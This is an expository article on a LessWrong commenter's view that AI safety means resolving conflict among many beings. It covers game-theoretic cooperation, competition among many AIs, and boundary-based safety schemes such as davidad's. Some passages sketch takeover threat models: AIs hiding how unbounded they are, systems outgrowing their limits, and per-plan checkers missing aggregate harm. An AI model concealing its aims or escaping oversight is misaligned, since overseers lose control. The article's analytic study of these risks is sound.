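# The gears to ascension on multi-agent alignment and cooperation among AIs and humans

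## The claim that AI safety means solving conflict between all beings

The gears to ascension is the pseudonym of a commenter on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that making AI safe means solving conflict among many beings, human and artificial, and that making one system obey one person would not be enough.

On their LessWrong profile they write that they want every human to be able to visit space often and come back to a clean and cosy world. They also ask others to publish fewer ideas for making current AI useful, whether through more capability or through what they call weak alignment. They make an exception for insights that clarify "the meta-problem of inter-being misalignment" so much that the gain outweighs the damage of making organisations, led by AIs or by people, more competitive. Inter-being misalignment is their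 phrase for a conflict of aims between any beings, whether human, animal or artificial. If much of the danger lies in what rival organisations do to one another with AI that works, then even somewhat better-behaved AI could do harm, which would explain why someone who wants AI to be safe would make this request.

The gears to ascension's written record is informal and goes back at least to September 2018, when they posted *thought* (2018), a note complaining that LessWrong had too little short writing. *Stuff I found online* (2023) gathers sixteen of their posts, mostly links to papers and videos, for what they call the "inter-agency safety/ai safety community". The Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work, lists further remarks under *All of the gears to ascension's Comments + Replies*. In one, they try to clear up a misunderstanding about reward in machine learning, and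 in another they complain that a safety test of a model was shallow. Their most direct statement of the central claim is also a comment, which they labelled "informed speculation dictated to phone in excitement; lit search needed".

### One principal or many

Researchers often describe alignment as a problem involving two parties. Matuschak, in *AI alignment*, defines the technical problem as creating a system that does what its operator would intend. *The self-unalignment problem*, a LessWrong post, describes the usual framing as a system A, a system H, and a relation f between them such that A does what H wants. The person or group in H's place is the principal, and single-principal alignment means making one AI system do what one principal wants. Multi-agent alignment means making the combined actions of many AI systems and people safe for all of them.

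Suppose two houses share a well, and the owner of one asks an AI assistant to keep the garden green. The assistant understands the request exactly, breaks no law, and pumps at night when water is plentiful. By August the neighbour's tap runs dry. As single-principal alignment, this is a complete success. The neighbour then buys an equally good assistant, and the two assistants compete for the water until the well is empty. Each did what its principal asked, but both owners are worse off than they were without assistants.

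Repairing the relation between A and H would do nothing here, because that relation is working and the person it harms is outside it. Matuschak makes the general point that an aligned AI still poses terrible risk. It is much less clear how that risk changes when there are billions of assistants. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk on competition among AI systems, contrasts the familiar picture of a single dominant AI, where the task is at least easy to name, with a world of trillions of AIs, which hardly anyone has explored. That is a reason to study worlds with many AIs, but it does not yet show that safety depends on ending the conflicts among them.

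### Which humans?

The central claim appears in a comment answering a question Geoffrey Miller asked in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022). Miller, who had studied evolutionary psychology for thirty years and called himself a relative newcomer to AI safety, noticed that alignment researchers tend to picture an AI that either serves a single user, like a self-driving car with one passenger, or has to avoid catastrophe for all 7.8 billion people. Most of human life falls in between, in groups whose members share some interests but not others.

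One of Miller's examples is a household robot that serves a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. It cannot please all five, and like a butler or nanny, it has to find a way through the family's feuds. Another example is an AI that gives tactical advice to an American platoon. The lieutenant and the sergeants want victory and survival, but they differ in career plans, family situations and appetite for risk. The soldiers have their own goals, and a few hundred enemy fighters and a few thousand civilians are also on the battlefield. The Pentagon office that ordered the system is not there to teach it.

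The last detail matters because Miller is thinking of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what a person wants by interacting with them. One person has one set of wants to infer, but Miller argues that when many people form and break alliances, the game theory soon becomes too complicated for such a system. That leaves open whether the AI should align with the buyer, the most frequent user, the people its behaviour affects most, or whoever the company's lawyers consider the greatest legal threat.

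One commenter replied that the conflicts matter less than they seem to, because an AI could start with improvements that would please almost everyone, such as saving people who are dying of cancer. Miller agreed in principle but doubted that this would work in practice, pointing out that many people regard mortality as natural and good, and might see an AI that invented regenerative medicine as evil. The exchange doesn't settle how much people agree on, but it shows that "aligned with humanity" means little until someone specifies what an AI should do where people disagree.

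### The answer, step by step

The gears to ascension accepted the difficulty Miller raised and treated it as the central problem of AI safety. They wrote that the core of safety for strongly superintelligent AI is to find the set of actions that satisfies the needs of as many beings as possible, and that the question is how to aim for that with minimal regret.

The comment contains no formula, but its idea has a standard form. Each being *i* has a set *S*ᵢ of outcomes it can accept, and the goal is to find an action whose outcome lies in every *S*ᵢ or, if none does, in as many as possible. This differs from maximising total welfare, where small gains for many people can outweigh the ruin of one. In decision theory, regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the result of the best available choice. The writer applies the term to the process of aiming, so the worry seems to be how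 much the world loses through mistakes along the way.

If the well's owner needs at least 300 litres a day and the neighbour at least 200, a daily yield of 600 litres can be shared in many ways that satisfy both. If the well yields only 400, no division satisfies both, and "as many as possible" means satisfying one household but not the other.

The writer also leaves open what the actions should satisfy ("preferences/values/needs/etc") and for whom ("humans/mammals/life forms/agents/etc"), and much depends on both. Meeting the basic needs of all humans is a hard but familiar kind of task. Meeting the preferences of all agents may be incoherent, since some agents prefer that others lose. If every life form counts, the wolf's needs conflict with the deer's.

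The writer's central claim is that fully solving AI safety cannot be less than "fully and completely solving conflict between all beings". They introduce it with "in other words", as a restatement, but it is much stronger than the earlier goal of satisfying as many beings as possible. That goal can be met with some conflict left over, as the example of the 400-litre well shows.

One merit of the claim is that it covers the traditional fear of a disobedient machine as well as the quarrel over the well, since an AI that pursues its own aims against the people who built it is also a case of conflict between beings. It leaves out plain malfunction, such as a system that misreads an instruction and floods the cellar, because that involves no such conflict.

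The writer suggests that a key step is to drastically increase the resources available to each agent, and would not be surprised if most of the practical answer turned out to be something as simple as "a really big power plant". This works for the well, because enough energy to pump from deeper or desalinate seawater would raise the supply from 400 litres to 600 and end the dispute. More resources help less in disputes over things that nobody can produce more of. The platoon and its enemy cannot both win the battle, and the people who would reject regenerative medicine do not object to its price.

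Their other guess, about war, is that a perfect solution to the hard version of the problem would look like a series of proofs in the style of game theory, showing every military in the world "unilaterally stronger paths towards least conflict" in terms that the humans in command can understand. On the natural reading of "unilaterally", a general who took the peaceful path would do better whatever the other generals did. Game theorists call such a course dominant. In symbols, if *a*\* is the peaceful course, *a* any alternative and *b* whatever the others choose, then *u*(*a*\*, *b*) ≥ *u*(*a*, *b*) for every *b*, where *u* measures how well that military fares.

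A proof can show that peace is the dominant choice only if it is. In a simple arms race, each side does better by arming whether or not the other does, so no valid proof could show that disarming is better unless the payoffs changed first. The comment mentions one possible way to change them in passing, "effectively-perfect defense analysis". If no attack could succeed, offensive weapons would give no advantage. The proofs would therefore come only after abundance or better defences had made peace the better choice, and the comment does not explain how to reach that point. In the meantime, the writer recommends research on collective intelligence and cooperative learning, and suggests that AI could mediate between people whose preferences conflict.

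Miller replied that the worry was exactly that nothing can end all conflict, because beings that reproduce and compete for finite resources will keep having their own interests.

### One stack of problems

A broader version of the thought appears in a LessWrong discussion. *Aligned with what?* asks, more bluntly than Miller, when anyone discovered an objective definition of "good" and what alignment could mean without one. A commenter replied by separating the question of how to align an AI from the question of what to align it to. The commenter said that people have neither an agreed goal nor a working method, and that it would be prudent to find the method first because by the time humanity settles on a goal it may be too late.

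Another commenter rejected the split, saying that a solution to either half would solve both. The commenter described international relations, steering complex systems towards stability, conflict resolution between beings, negotiation within a single mind and biosecurity as "the same stack of problems", and also included ending war and the way cells protect and heal each other and repel invaders. All of these, in the commenter's view, involve the question of how a piece of matter can determine whether another piece is in a shape that is safe and helpful for it, by the consensus of its own parts.

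The gears to ascension then asks in the comment how two such pieces can become honest with each other without either exploiting the other, how to prevent openness where it is unsafe, and how to create it where it is needed. The commenter compares the whole to a problem in economics and calls for feedback at many scales that tracks damage, fuel and help with repair.

The test fits cases as different as an immune cell meeting a bacterium and a state whose neighbour offers a treaty, since both have to make a judgement of this kind. It also presupposes a line between self and other, the kind of line that *“Membranes” is better terminology than “boundaries” alone* proposes to call a membrane. The phrase about consensus raises Miller's question again within the self, because a family or a nation that must judge an outsider by the consensus of its members has to reach that consensus first.

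Two replies in the *Aligned with what?* thread identify a weakness in this claim. One grants that these are the same problem at some level of abstraction, but questions why the solution must lie at that level. The other points out that organisations and individual minds already have solutions of a sort to their inner conflicts, and that these solutions look quite different because the details matter a lot. It adds that artificial general intelligence (AI as broadly capable as a person) is probably less like any of these cases than they are like one another.

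The objections are strong against the claim that one solution would work everywhere. Antibodies recognise the shapes of molecules and arms inspectors count warheads, and neither method would help with the other task. The objections are weaker against the more modest claim that work on one problem can inform work on the others. Ngo, for example, holds in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that the principles of agency, of how beings act on their own aims, are the same at every scale, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment, and vice versa. A participant in the thread similarly said that the checks and balances that restrain people might at least give designers an idea of how to restrain programs. Such borrowing requires only some overlap between the problems, not a single stack, and whether each borrowed idea works in its new setting is a separate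 question.

### How much the argument supports

The central claim can mean that conflict is part of the AI safety problem, that AI safety requires reducing conflict, or that AI safety requires ending it. The writer's wording implies that a full solution, at least, requires ending conflict. Their argument shows at most that AI safety requires reducing conflict, and it needs further support to show even that.

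The examples of the well and Miller's household show that conflict is part of the problem, and the sceptics under Miller's post mostly disputed how urgent it is. One compared the question to arguing about where a rocket should go when nobody knows whether it will explode on the launch pad. Miller answered that the destination matters a great deal if most of humanity would delight in seeing rockets rain fire on its enemies. Both points hold. If people cannot make an AI serve anyone, they have to solve that problem too, and settling human conflicts would not solve it.

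The claim that safety requires reducing conflict needs a further premise, that powerful AI makes existing conflicts more dangerous. The writer's comment does not argue for this premise, though the worry about competitive organisations in the profile suggests it. Miller states it outright, warning that access to powerful AI could exacerbate the misalignments among families, companies, nations and religions. The premise is plausible for the same reason as the well example, because capable assistants carry out rival aims faster and more thoroughly than their owners could. It supports reducing destructive conflict, which need not involve much agreement. One commenter under Miller's post proposed that an AI should follow the orders of the relevant human authority within the limits of international human rights law, to rule out horrible outcomes, above all extinction. People could still disagree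 about nearly everything under such a rule.

The argument that safety requires ending conflict rests almost entirely on the word "fully". If a world is fully safe only when no being's aims threaten another's, the conclusion follows from the definition. In a guess about militaries, the writer refers instead to "least conflict", which is a more attainable standard. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* argues from human experience that alignment is never finished. Partners in a marriage keep aligning for as long as it lasts, and no nation has ever solved international relations. The rare permanent alliances, such as Monaco's with France, involve vastly unequal power or unusual geography, and the post suggests that humanity would probably be in Monaco's position in an alliance with a powerful AI.

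Past failures don't prove that ending conflict is impossible, and better tools might make it achievable. The example of Monaco points to a different problem. Conflict can end because one party becomes too strong to oppose, and the resulting peace could still fail the writer's original condition that the outcome satisfy the needs of as many beings as possible.

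## Whether competition can be made to favour cooperation

Miller objects to the gears to ascension's view, arguing from natural selection that competing beings will always have interests of their own. Miller sees no way for evolution to produce a "single happy collective global super-organism", and adds that without one, no AI can be fully aligned with humanity.

This is a good argument against expecting a world in which nobody's interests diverge, but peace may not require that. Two bakers on the same street will always want the same customers, yet neither attacks the other's shop. Their competition can reward better bread or sabotage, depending partly on rules that people can change.

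The reply to Miller follows the same reasoning. GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, shows it without a name, so only its style and its place in the exchange suggest that the gears to ascension wrote it. The writer argues that nobody has to abolish evolution, because closing off a large share of its possible paths would be enough, but that people cannot intervene fast enough to build safeguards against destructive competition into everything. The writer also thinks some paths must be closed permanently, and for those wants a trustworthy map of permanently unacceptable strategies that forbids the smallest possible set of behaviours. A small set of prohibitions can still close many paths, because each one can rule out many futures. A ban on arson, for example, rules out every future in which a business wins by burning down its rivals, while leaving businesses free to compete on prices and recipes.

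The writer suspects that a continuous version of generous tit-for-tat will matter for drawing the map, as will a way to make all life respect the agency of all other life. They concede that a closed evolutionary system stays stable for long only if growth slows, so every gene would need something like a map of why it should not compete destructively. This is a smaller version of Miller's problem, because a gene that restrains its growth is outcompeted by one that doesn't, unless something penalises the faster one. The writer does not say who or what would do that.

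The gears to ascension ends by predicting that evolution is "effectively guaranteed" to converge on agents who understand game theory so well that they never again have a war or a catastrophic misunderstanding about violence. For some purposes, such agents would act as one. The writer is unsure whether anything significant of today's life, genetic or cultural, will be left by then. They think that depends on making mutual aid the only factor of evolution, which they believe people can do.

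### Forgiveness and mistakes

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the standard model for studying when self-interested players cooperate. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting is always better because it earns 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Over many rounds, each player also has to consider how the other will react.

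A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's last move. Anatol Rapoport suggested the strategy, which became famous by winning Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains that nobody can exploit such a player for long, because a defector who wants to return to mutual cooperation must first give back the extra income.

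Mistakes spoil this. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and Ann defects by accident. Ben retaliates in the next round, just as Ann, copying Ben's last move, goes back to cooperating. Ann then retaliates for Ben's retaliation, and they take turns getting 5 and 0, an average of 2.5, until another mistake leads to either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Over a long game they spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible combinations of moves, so each averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if they had chosen their moves by tossing coins. Making mistakes rarer does not raise this long-run average, because each bad spell then lasts longer.

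A generous tit-for-tat player sometimes cooperates after a defection. Frozen Evolution puts the rate of forgiveness at 30 per cent, citing 1992 work by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. The rate cannot be much higher without rewarding defection. Someone who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 in the first round (5 instead of 3). If the other player forgives with probability *q*, there is a 1 − *q* chance that they retaliate and the defector loses 3 in the next round. Defecting brings no net gain as long as 3(1 − *q*) ≥ 2, so *q* can be at most one third.

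Forgiving some defections recovers most of the payoff lost to mistakes. If each player makes a mistake in 1 per cent of moves, two players who forgive a third of defections average about 2.97, against 2.25 without forgiveness. Forgiving only a tenth gives 2.91.

The writer does not define the continuous version, but a natural reading is that players can cooperate by degrees. If each player matches the other's last level of cooperation and then closes a third of the gap to full cooperation, a gap of 0.9 shrinks to 0.6, then 0.4, then about 0.27, and the retaliation fades. Under plain matching it would continue indefinitely. Armies and companies rarely face a choice between full cooperation and full betrayal, so this version probably suits them better than the original game.

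### When one side can win for good

All of this works because the injured player is still there in the next round. The future's importance is clearest against a player who never forgives a defection. If δ is the weight of the next round relative to this one, cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting if δ is at least one half.

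As an illustration, suppose one rule changes and one side is strong enough to attack, win permanently and take 5 in every round from then on. Attacking then yields 5/(1 − δ) and cooperating yields 3/(1 − δ), so the stronger side does better by attacking at any discount rate. Patience and forgiveness make no difference, because the victim never gets a turn to retaliate.

If the attack succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise leaves the attacker with 1 in every round, the attacker averages 5*p* + (1 − *p*) per round, which exceeds 3 when *p* is above one half. In this version, the chance of failure is what deters the attacker, so the writer's passing remark about near-perfect defence matters more than the strategy they name. Generous tit-for-tat restores cooperation between players who can hurt each other, but it gives a much stronger player no reason to hold back.

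### Whether evolution has to end in peace

Even among equals, the word "guaranteed" has little mathematical support. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. A pure strategy is one that leaves nothing to chance. *No Pure Strategy Is Evolutionarily Stable in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) shows what its title states, provided the future counts for enough.

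In a population of tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes, a player who retaliates only after two defections in a row behaves exactly like everyone else, so selection favours neither strategy. That changes if a few suspicious players arrive, who defect in the first round and then play tit-for-tat. Against them, an ordinary tit-for-tat player alternates between scoring 5 and 0, an average of 2.5, while the more patient player ignores the first defection and soon scores 3 a round, so the patient strategy spreads. But a player who defects every other round can alternate between 5 and 3 against patient players, an average of 4, so cheats may invade next. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* likewise notes that a combination of strategies can invade tit-for-tat.

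*The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) cites this result and a later paper whose title gives a partial answer, *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*. Mistakes reveal differences between strategies that would otherwise stay hidden, so selection can act on them. But permanent hostility can also be stable, because among players who always defect, anyone who tries cooperating does worse.

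A population can also cycle between cooperation and defection. Forgiving players do well where mistakes happen, and among them players who never retaliate do almost as well. If enough of these unconditional cooperators accumulate, defectors can exploit them and spread. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* adds that the cycling does not occur if some individuals are always incapable of cooperation, presumably because their presence keeps retaliation worthwhile. This is a problem for a plan to remove destructive strategies permanently, since a population that has not met a defector for generations may have lost its defences against them.

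*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) recounts how win-stay, lose-shift overtook generous tit-for-tat in evolutionary models. A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats a move that earned 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0. When one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round, earn 1 each, and go back to cooperating. With mistakes in 1 per cent of moves, they average about 2.95, slightly less than a pair playing generous tit-for-tat. But a player who accidentally defects against someone who never retaliates earns 5 and keeps defecting. This exploitation prevents unconditional cooperators from accumulating, which is how the population avoids the cycle. That makes it a poor model of success for someone who wants all life to respect the agency of all other life.

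The result is also fragile. With the payoffs used here, a lone player who always defects gets just under 3 a round from win-stay, lose-shift players, a little more than they get from one another. If the reward for mutual cooperation is raised from 3 to 3.5, the defector scores well below them. Brembs (1996) reviewed fifteen years of such work in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* and concluded that changing any of the game's many parameters changes the outcome.

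The order in which strategies spread also matters. Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, a journalist's account of Nowak and Sigmund's research, describes how generous players could not establish themselves alone and needed help from harsher ones, who later disappeared. They needed help because a player who forgives a third of the time averages two thirds of a point against constant defectors, less than the 1 point that defectors get from each other. A strict tit-for-tat player loses only the first round. Anyone drawing the writer's map of forbidden strategies would have to be careful about ruling out harsh retaliation, since it may be a stage on the way to forgiveness.

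None of this refutes the prediction, because the writer has in mind agents that understand game theory rather than fixed rules subject to selection. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise the whole tradition because tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift are inflexible automata that cannot infer what another player is thinking. Agents that can make such inferences may find agreements that the automata miss, but they may also be better at recognising when an attack would succeed. It is reasonable to hope that such agents will converge on peace, but the repeated game does not guarantee it.

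### Roughly equal power

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more optimistic about competition than most people who worry about it. In the talk on worlds with trillions of AIs, given in San Diego in December 2025, Millidge responds to the fear that, because AIs copy themselves quickly, competition among them could become so fierce that any value that doesn't help them gain power disappears. The blogger Scott Alexander made this fear famous under the name Moloch.

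Millidge answers that competition this severe already exists and has not had that effect. The ocean offers plankton almost no separate niches, yet no one species has displaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. In this account, human kindness also comes from competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight alone. Anger supports cooperation by making people punish those who break the social contract, and envy supports it by working against differences in power large enough to let one agent ignore everybody else.

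The plankton are evidence for diversity and say little about kindness. The argument from human history is stronger, but it holds only where the conditions that shaped human values hold, and Millidge lists these openly. The agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They need something to gain from each other, memories of past dealings, and enough communication to make agreements. They also need limits on their ability to calculate. A rule such as "thou shalt not steal" is a cheap summary of the fact that stealing usually ends badly, and an agent that could work out every exception would have no use for the rule. (Millidge calls forgiving tit-for-tat the optimal strategy for the repeated game, which is more than the research on it supports.)

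AIs may not meet these conditions. Some could be far stronger than others, or care about only one thing and so have little to trade. Others might merge, which would undermine a theory that assumes separate players. But Millidge also sees reasons to expect AIs to cooperate more than humans do, since they might exchange thoughts directly, remember every past betrayal and inspect one another's workings for signs of deceit.

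The talk distinguishes being more powerful than *anybody* from being more powerful than *everybody*. An agent that could beat any single rival may still lose to a coalition of all of them. In the attack game above, such a coalition keeps *p* below one half. Millidge therefore advises making as many AIs as possible well aligned, with overlapping values, so that they have both the numbers and the motive to stop the occasional one that is not.

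The argument is weak on what happens to humans. Cooperation among AIs of equal strength could produce honesty, fairness and even something like friendship among them, but still exclude people. Humans evolved all of these among themselves and still keep chickens in cages. Millidge seems aware of the problem, suggests that people might use brain-computer interfaces to join the AIs' society, and admits to having no good answers.

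### A shared system for punishing defectors

plex, the pseudonym of someone who has worked in AI safety for a decade, doubts that a balance among many AIs would last. In a published conversation between plex and Tang (Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital affairs minister), plex describes agency as the ability to steer towards preferred futures. Among those futures are ones in which the agent can steer better still, so an early lead tends to grow. If human-level and far more capable agents share a world without strong principles to protect the humans, plex expects the humans to lose their influence fairly soon.

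Tang and plex discuss this using Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent Minds run enormous ships and look after the people on board. Plex argues that if the Minds were rivals for power, those that used fewer resources on their passengers would gradually outcompete the others. If a rule required every ship to carry 100,000 conscious humans, the Minds would end up meeting it with as few resources as possible. Tang compares this to an owner who meets a duty to keep a garden by using plastic plants.

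A small difference in growth rates can compound into a large difference in size. Suppose two Minds start at the same size, and one grows by 3 per cent a year while the other, which spends more on its passengers, grows by 2 per cent. After a century the first is 2.7 times as large as the second, and after five centuries about 130 times. Millidge would object that returns usually diminish with size, which would slow the divergence or stop it. Which pattern would hold for AIs matters a great deal, but neither writer offers evidence about it.

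On plex's reading, the passengers in the novels are safe because the Minds have something like merged values and would unite against any Mind that did something repulsive. Without a robust system of this kind at the top, plex writes, "the weeds grow step by step". Tang agrees, and adds that a well-governed community still loses to an armed newcomer whom nobody can punish. So Millidge and plex both rely on a coalition against defectors. Millidge expects it to form largely because of incentives, whereas plex thinks its members must commit to particular values in advance, because a series of small defections may never provoke a response.

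Players may also fail to notice those defections. Every strategy in the repeated game assumes that a player can see what the other side did. plex describes a spectrum from bounded AI systems to unbounded ones, which pursue their aims without built-in limits, and holds that finding out where a competitor is on it takes much more effort than hiding one's own position. This contradicts Millidge's hope that AIs will be able to read each other's minds. If plex is right, forgiveness becomes dangerous, since a player who cannot distinguish a mistake from a concealed attack will forgive both.

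Tang is more confident that people can enforce limits, and points to Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer and that manufacturers stopped making. plex replied that manufacturers had good, cheap replacements. Tang responded that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out such chemicals, set its deadlines before the alternatives were viable at scale, which forced companies to develop them. That correction is fair and shows that rules can change what is profitable, but it does not answer plex's other point, that nobody has yet held back a technology comparable to AI in economic and strategic importance.

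Tang would build the shared system from the bottom up. Communities would first learn to govern the AI they already have, such as recommendation algorithms, and then use better-coordinated institutions to supervise local AI stewards that each care for one community. plex likes every step except the stewards, because plex thinks a capable system with some control over its own development would tend to outgrow its limits. Both agree that one good outcome would be a civilisation coordinated enough to notice that the next step is unsafe and not take it. In a note after the conversation, plex still expects a stable world with very powerful AIs to require a theory of alignment that holds at any level of capability, but calls Tang's work on coordination among the most useful approaches they have seen.

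Both also want the system at the top to prevent very bad things while leaving the agents beneath it free to flourish. To do that, the system needs a definition of harm that a rival cannot satisfy with fakes such as plastic plants, and a count of passengers does not provide one.

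## Protecting the boundaries of many beings instead of obeying one

One candidate definition of harm that covers many beings at once is damage to a boundary. The AI researcher Andrew Critch developed the idea in a series of LessWrong posts that began in July 2022. Chris Lakin, who also posts as Chipmonk, gathered related work in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), which quotes Critch's definition of a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of physical or abstract space. Critch's examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a digital firewall and a national border. In each case, events on one side affect the other mostly through a few channels, such as a gate or a network port.

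Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, calls boundaries a concept missing from the axioms of game theory and bargaining theory. The repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, starts with two players and a table of payoffs but doesn't specify what makes each player a separate being or what belongs to it. Critch also wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024) gives a simple example, in which respecting a bacterium means leaving its membrane intact, without having to find out what the bacterium wants.

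Protecting boundaries would make it easier to achieve the gears to ascension's goal of satisfying as many beings as possible. The five people in Miller's household want different things from their robot, but all five can be free from physical harm and manipulation at the same time.

### Why "membranes"

The gears to ascension's confirmed contribution to this work is a 2023 post, written with Lakin, that argues for the word "membranes" over "boundaries". Lakin lists it among the best posts on the subject in *Boundaries (membranes) for AI safety*. Their main complaint about "boundaries" is that people already use the word for something else, and Lakin lost a whole December to the confusion. Someone who says "you yelled at me and that crosses my boundaries" is describing a rule about how others should treat them, and such rules vary with the preferences of whoever sets them.

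The other common meaning, a line that marks the edge of an area, also misled people. Unlike a line on a map, a membrane needs upkeep, and a cell that stops maintaining its membrane dies. A membrane also lets some things through and stops others. The two writers admitted that the word "membrane" suggests something physical, which makes it awkward for a boundary around information.

Critch replied that the choice of the word "boundaries" was deliberate. Critch thought LessWrong readers paid too little attention to how often social norms concern when and how to cross a boundary, and that the familiar word might make them notice.

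An AI that enforces boundaries has to distinguish them from preferences. One commenter described a man who threatens to shoot anybody who says a certain thing. If a threat were enough to create a boundary, his could cover other people's conversations, and an AI that protected every declared boundary would again have to choose among conflicting preferences.

### What davidad wants to defend

The AI safety researcher davidad has made boundaries part of a plan for building powerful AI. According to a January 2023 comment, davidad's favourite aim for such a system was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". davidad considered this much less ambitious than teaching an AI human values, and less unnatural than corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

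Under the Open Agency Architecture, people first build a formal model of the world and write down what must not happen in it, with language models helping them express this precisely. A very capable AI, isolated from the outside world, then proposes plans for limited tasks over limited periods. People use only the plans that verifiably meet the safety criteria, including a ban on violating the natural boundaries of humans. The AI does not need to value humans for their own sake.

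The plan rests on what davidad calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. The hypothesis is that there is some set of features of a possible future, such as the amount of damage to human boundaries, that people can understand and that can feasibly all be kept near zero, and that doing so makes human survival very likely. The system still has a principal who chooses its tasks, but the prohibitions would protect everyone else from that principal's requests.

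Much of what people want from AI falls outside boundary protection. According to an explanation of the plan quoted in Lakin's compilation, the architecture could probably prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, because cancer happens inside the boundary. In *what does davidad want from "boundaries"?* (2024), Lakin suggested that locating and protecting the important boundaries would achieve a lot, but not all, of what "safety" should mean. davidad agreed, and wanted humans involved in building the model of what exists in the world.

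### Measuring a breach

Critch's formal version divides the world into an inside *V*, an environment *E* and a boundary between them. The boundary has a passive part *P*, through which the environment affects the inside, and an active part *A*, through which the inside affects the environment. For a person, *P* might be what reaches the senses and *A* might be speech and movement.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off two other sets from each other: once the blanket's state is known, learning about one side tells an observer nothing more about the other. For a boundary over time, this means that someone who knows a person's present inside and boundary could not predict that person's next state any better by looking at the environment as well. Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the leak inwards, or infiltration, at each step:

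*I*(*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁ ; *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ)

Here *I* is conditional mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the environment adds to a prediction of the person's next state. It is zero for a perfect Markov blanket. A matching formula covers privacy by measuring outward leaks, called exfiltration.

Suppose Ann's neighbour tosses a coin to decide whether to urge her to go to bed or to stay up. Ann hears the advice and can follow or ignore it. Anyone who knows what she heard learns nothing more about what she does from the coin, so infiltration is zero even if the neighbour persuades her. Now suppose the coin decides whether the neighbour slips a sedative into her tea, which looks and tastes the same either way. If the drug always works and she would otherwise stay awake, the coin determines whether she sleeps, and infiltration is one bit. If the drug works nine times in ten, infiltration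 is about 0.76 bits.

The result depends heavily on what *P* includes. If *P* included the chemical contents of the tea, the sedative would have come through the boundary and infiltration would be zero. A commenter on Lakin's 2024 post raised the same problem for cells, which often let viruses in through the cells' own entry routes. The commenter could not say what distinguishes a virus from a nutrient without referring to what the cell prefers.

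Consent does not appear in the formula either. If the neighbour announces an injection and then forces it on Ann, she already knows what is coming, so information about the environment does not improve a prediction that she will sleep. Because the formula detects only hidden influence, it misses open force like this.

davidad's definition, given in a reply on the same post, copes better. An action pierces a boundary if it makes a model of the boundary predict worse than the best model that also allows influences to cross it freely. If the first model describes how people ordinarily respond to what they sense, it may give a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody falls asleep on hearing a sentence. The forced injection then costs the model about ten bits of prediction error. On this reading, davidad's measure is Critch's infiltration plus a penalty for any departure from ordinary human responses.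 Consent enters indirectly, because davidad exempts gifts as long as people have the usual control over whether to accept them.

### Harm that leaves the boundary intact

In a post, Lakin asked readers for safety violations that don't pierce a membrane, and they found many. GreaterWrong's copy of the thread omits the commenters' names. Lakin's compilation identifies davidad's reply, but the other arguments can't safely be attributed to the gears to ascension.

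One commenter asked about destroying all of somebody's food, withholding a cure and sealing an occupied house in concrete. davidad answered that sealing the house probably pierces a boundary, because people can normally walk out to the street, but that destroying the food almost surely does not and withholding the cure definitely does not. By the same reasoning, the assistant that pumps the shared well dry does not pierce the neighbour's boundary.

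davidad's remedy is to add a handful of positive goals, such as providing clean water and food and keeping the atmosphere hospitable. That answers the simple cases, including another commenter's worry about an AI that makes food unaffordable as a distant consequence of its work. It also brings back a question that boundaries were supposed to avoid. When the well yields too little for both households, a goal of providing water does not determine who gets it.

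The commenter who worried about food prices also imagined a billion AI systems that each release a little toxic gas and together make the planet uninhabitable. A checker that examines one plan at a time could approve every plan if each adds only a billionth of the lethal amount. A goal for the atmosphere helps only if somebody applies it to the total, so the systems must share a budget or their checkers must share information. The commenter would leave control of the total to governments, and nobody in the thread offered a way to include it in the check.

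Persuasion is the gap that davidad concedes most openly. Advertising that works through ordinary channels of influence pierces no boundary, yet davidad thinks ordinary advertising is already pretty bad. One proposed fix is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all and have supervisory AIs reject any action they can interpret as a message. A commenter doubted that anyone would accept such limits while advertisers and rival countries gain from breaking them, and wanted membranes that protect people against any attacker. The ban would also be a large sacrifice, since conversation is much of what people use AI for.

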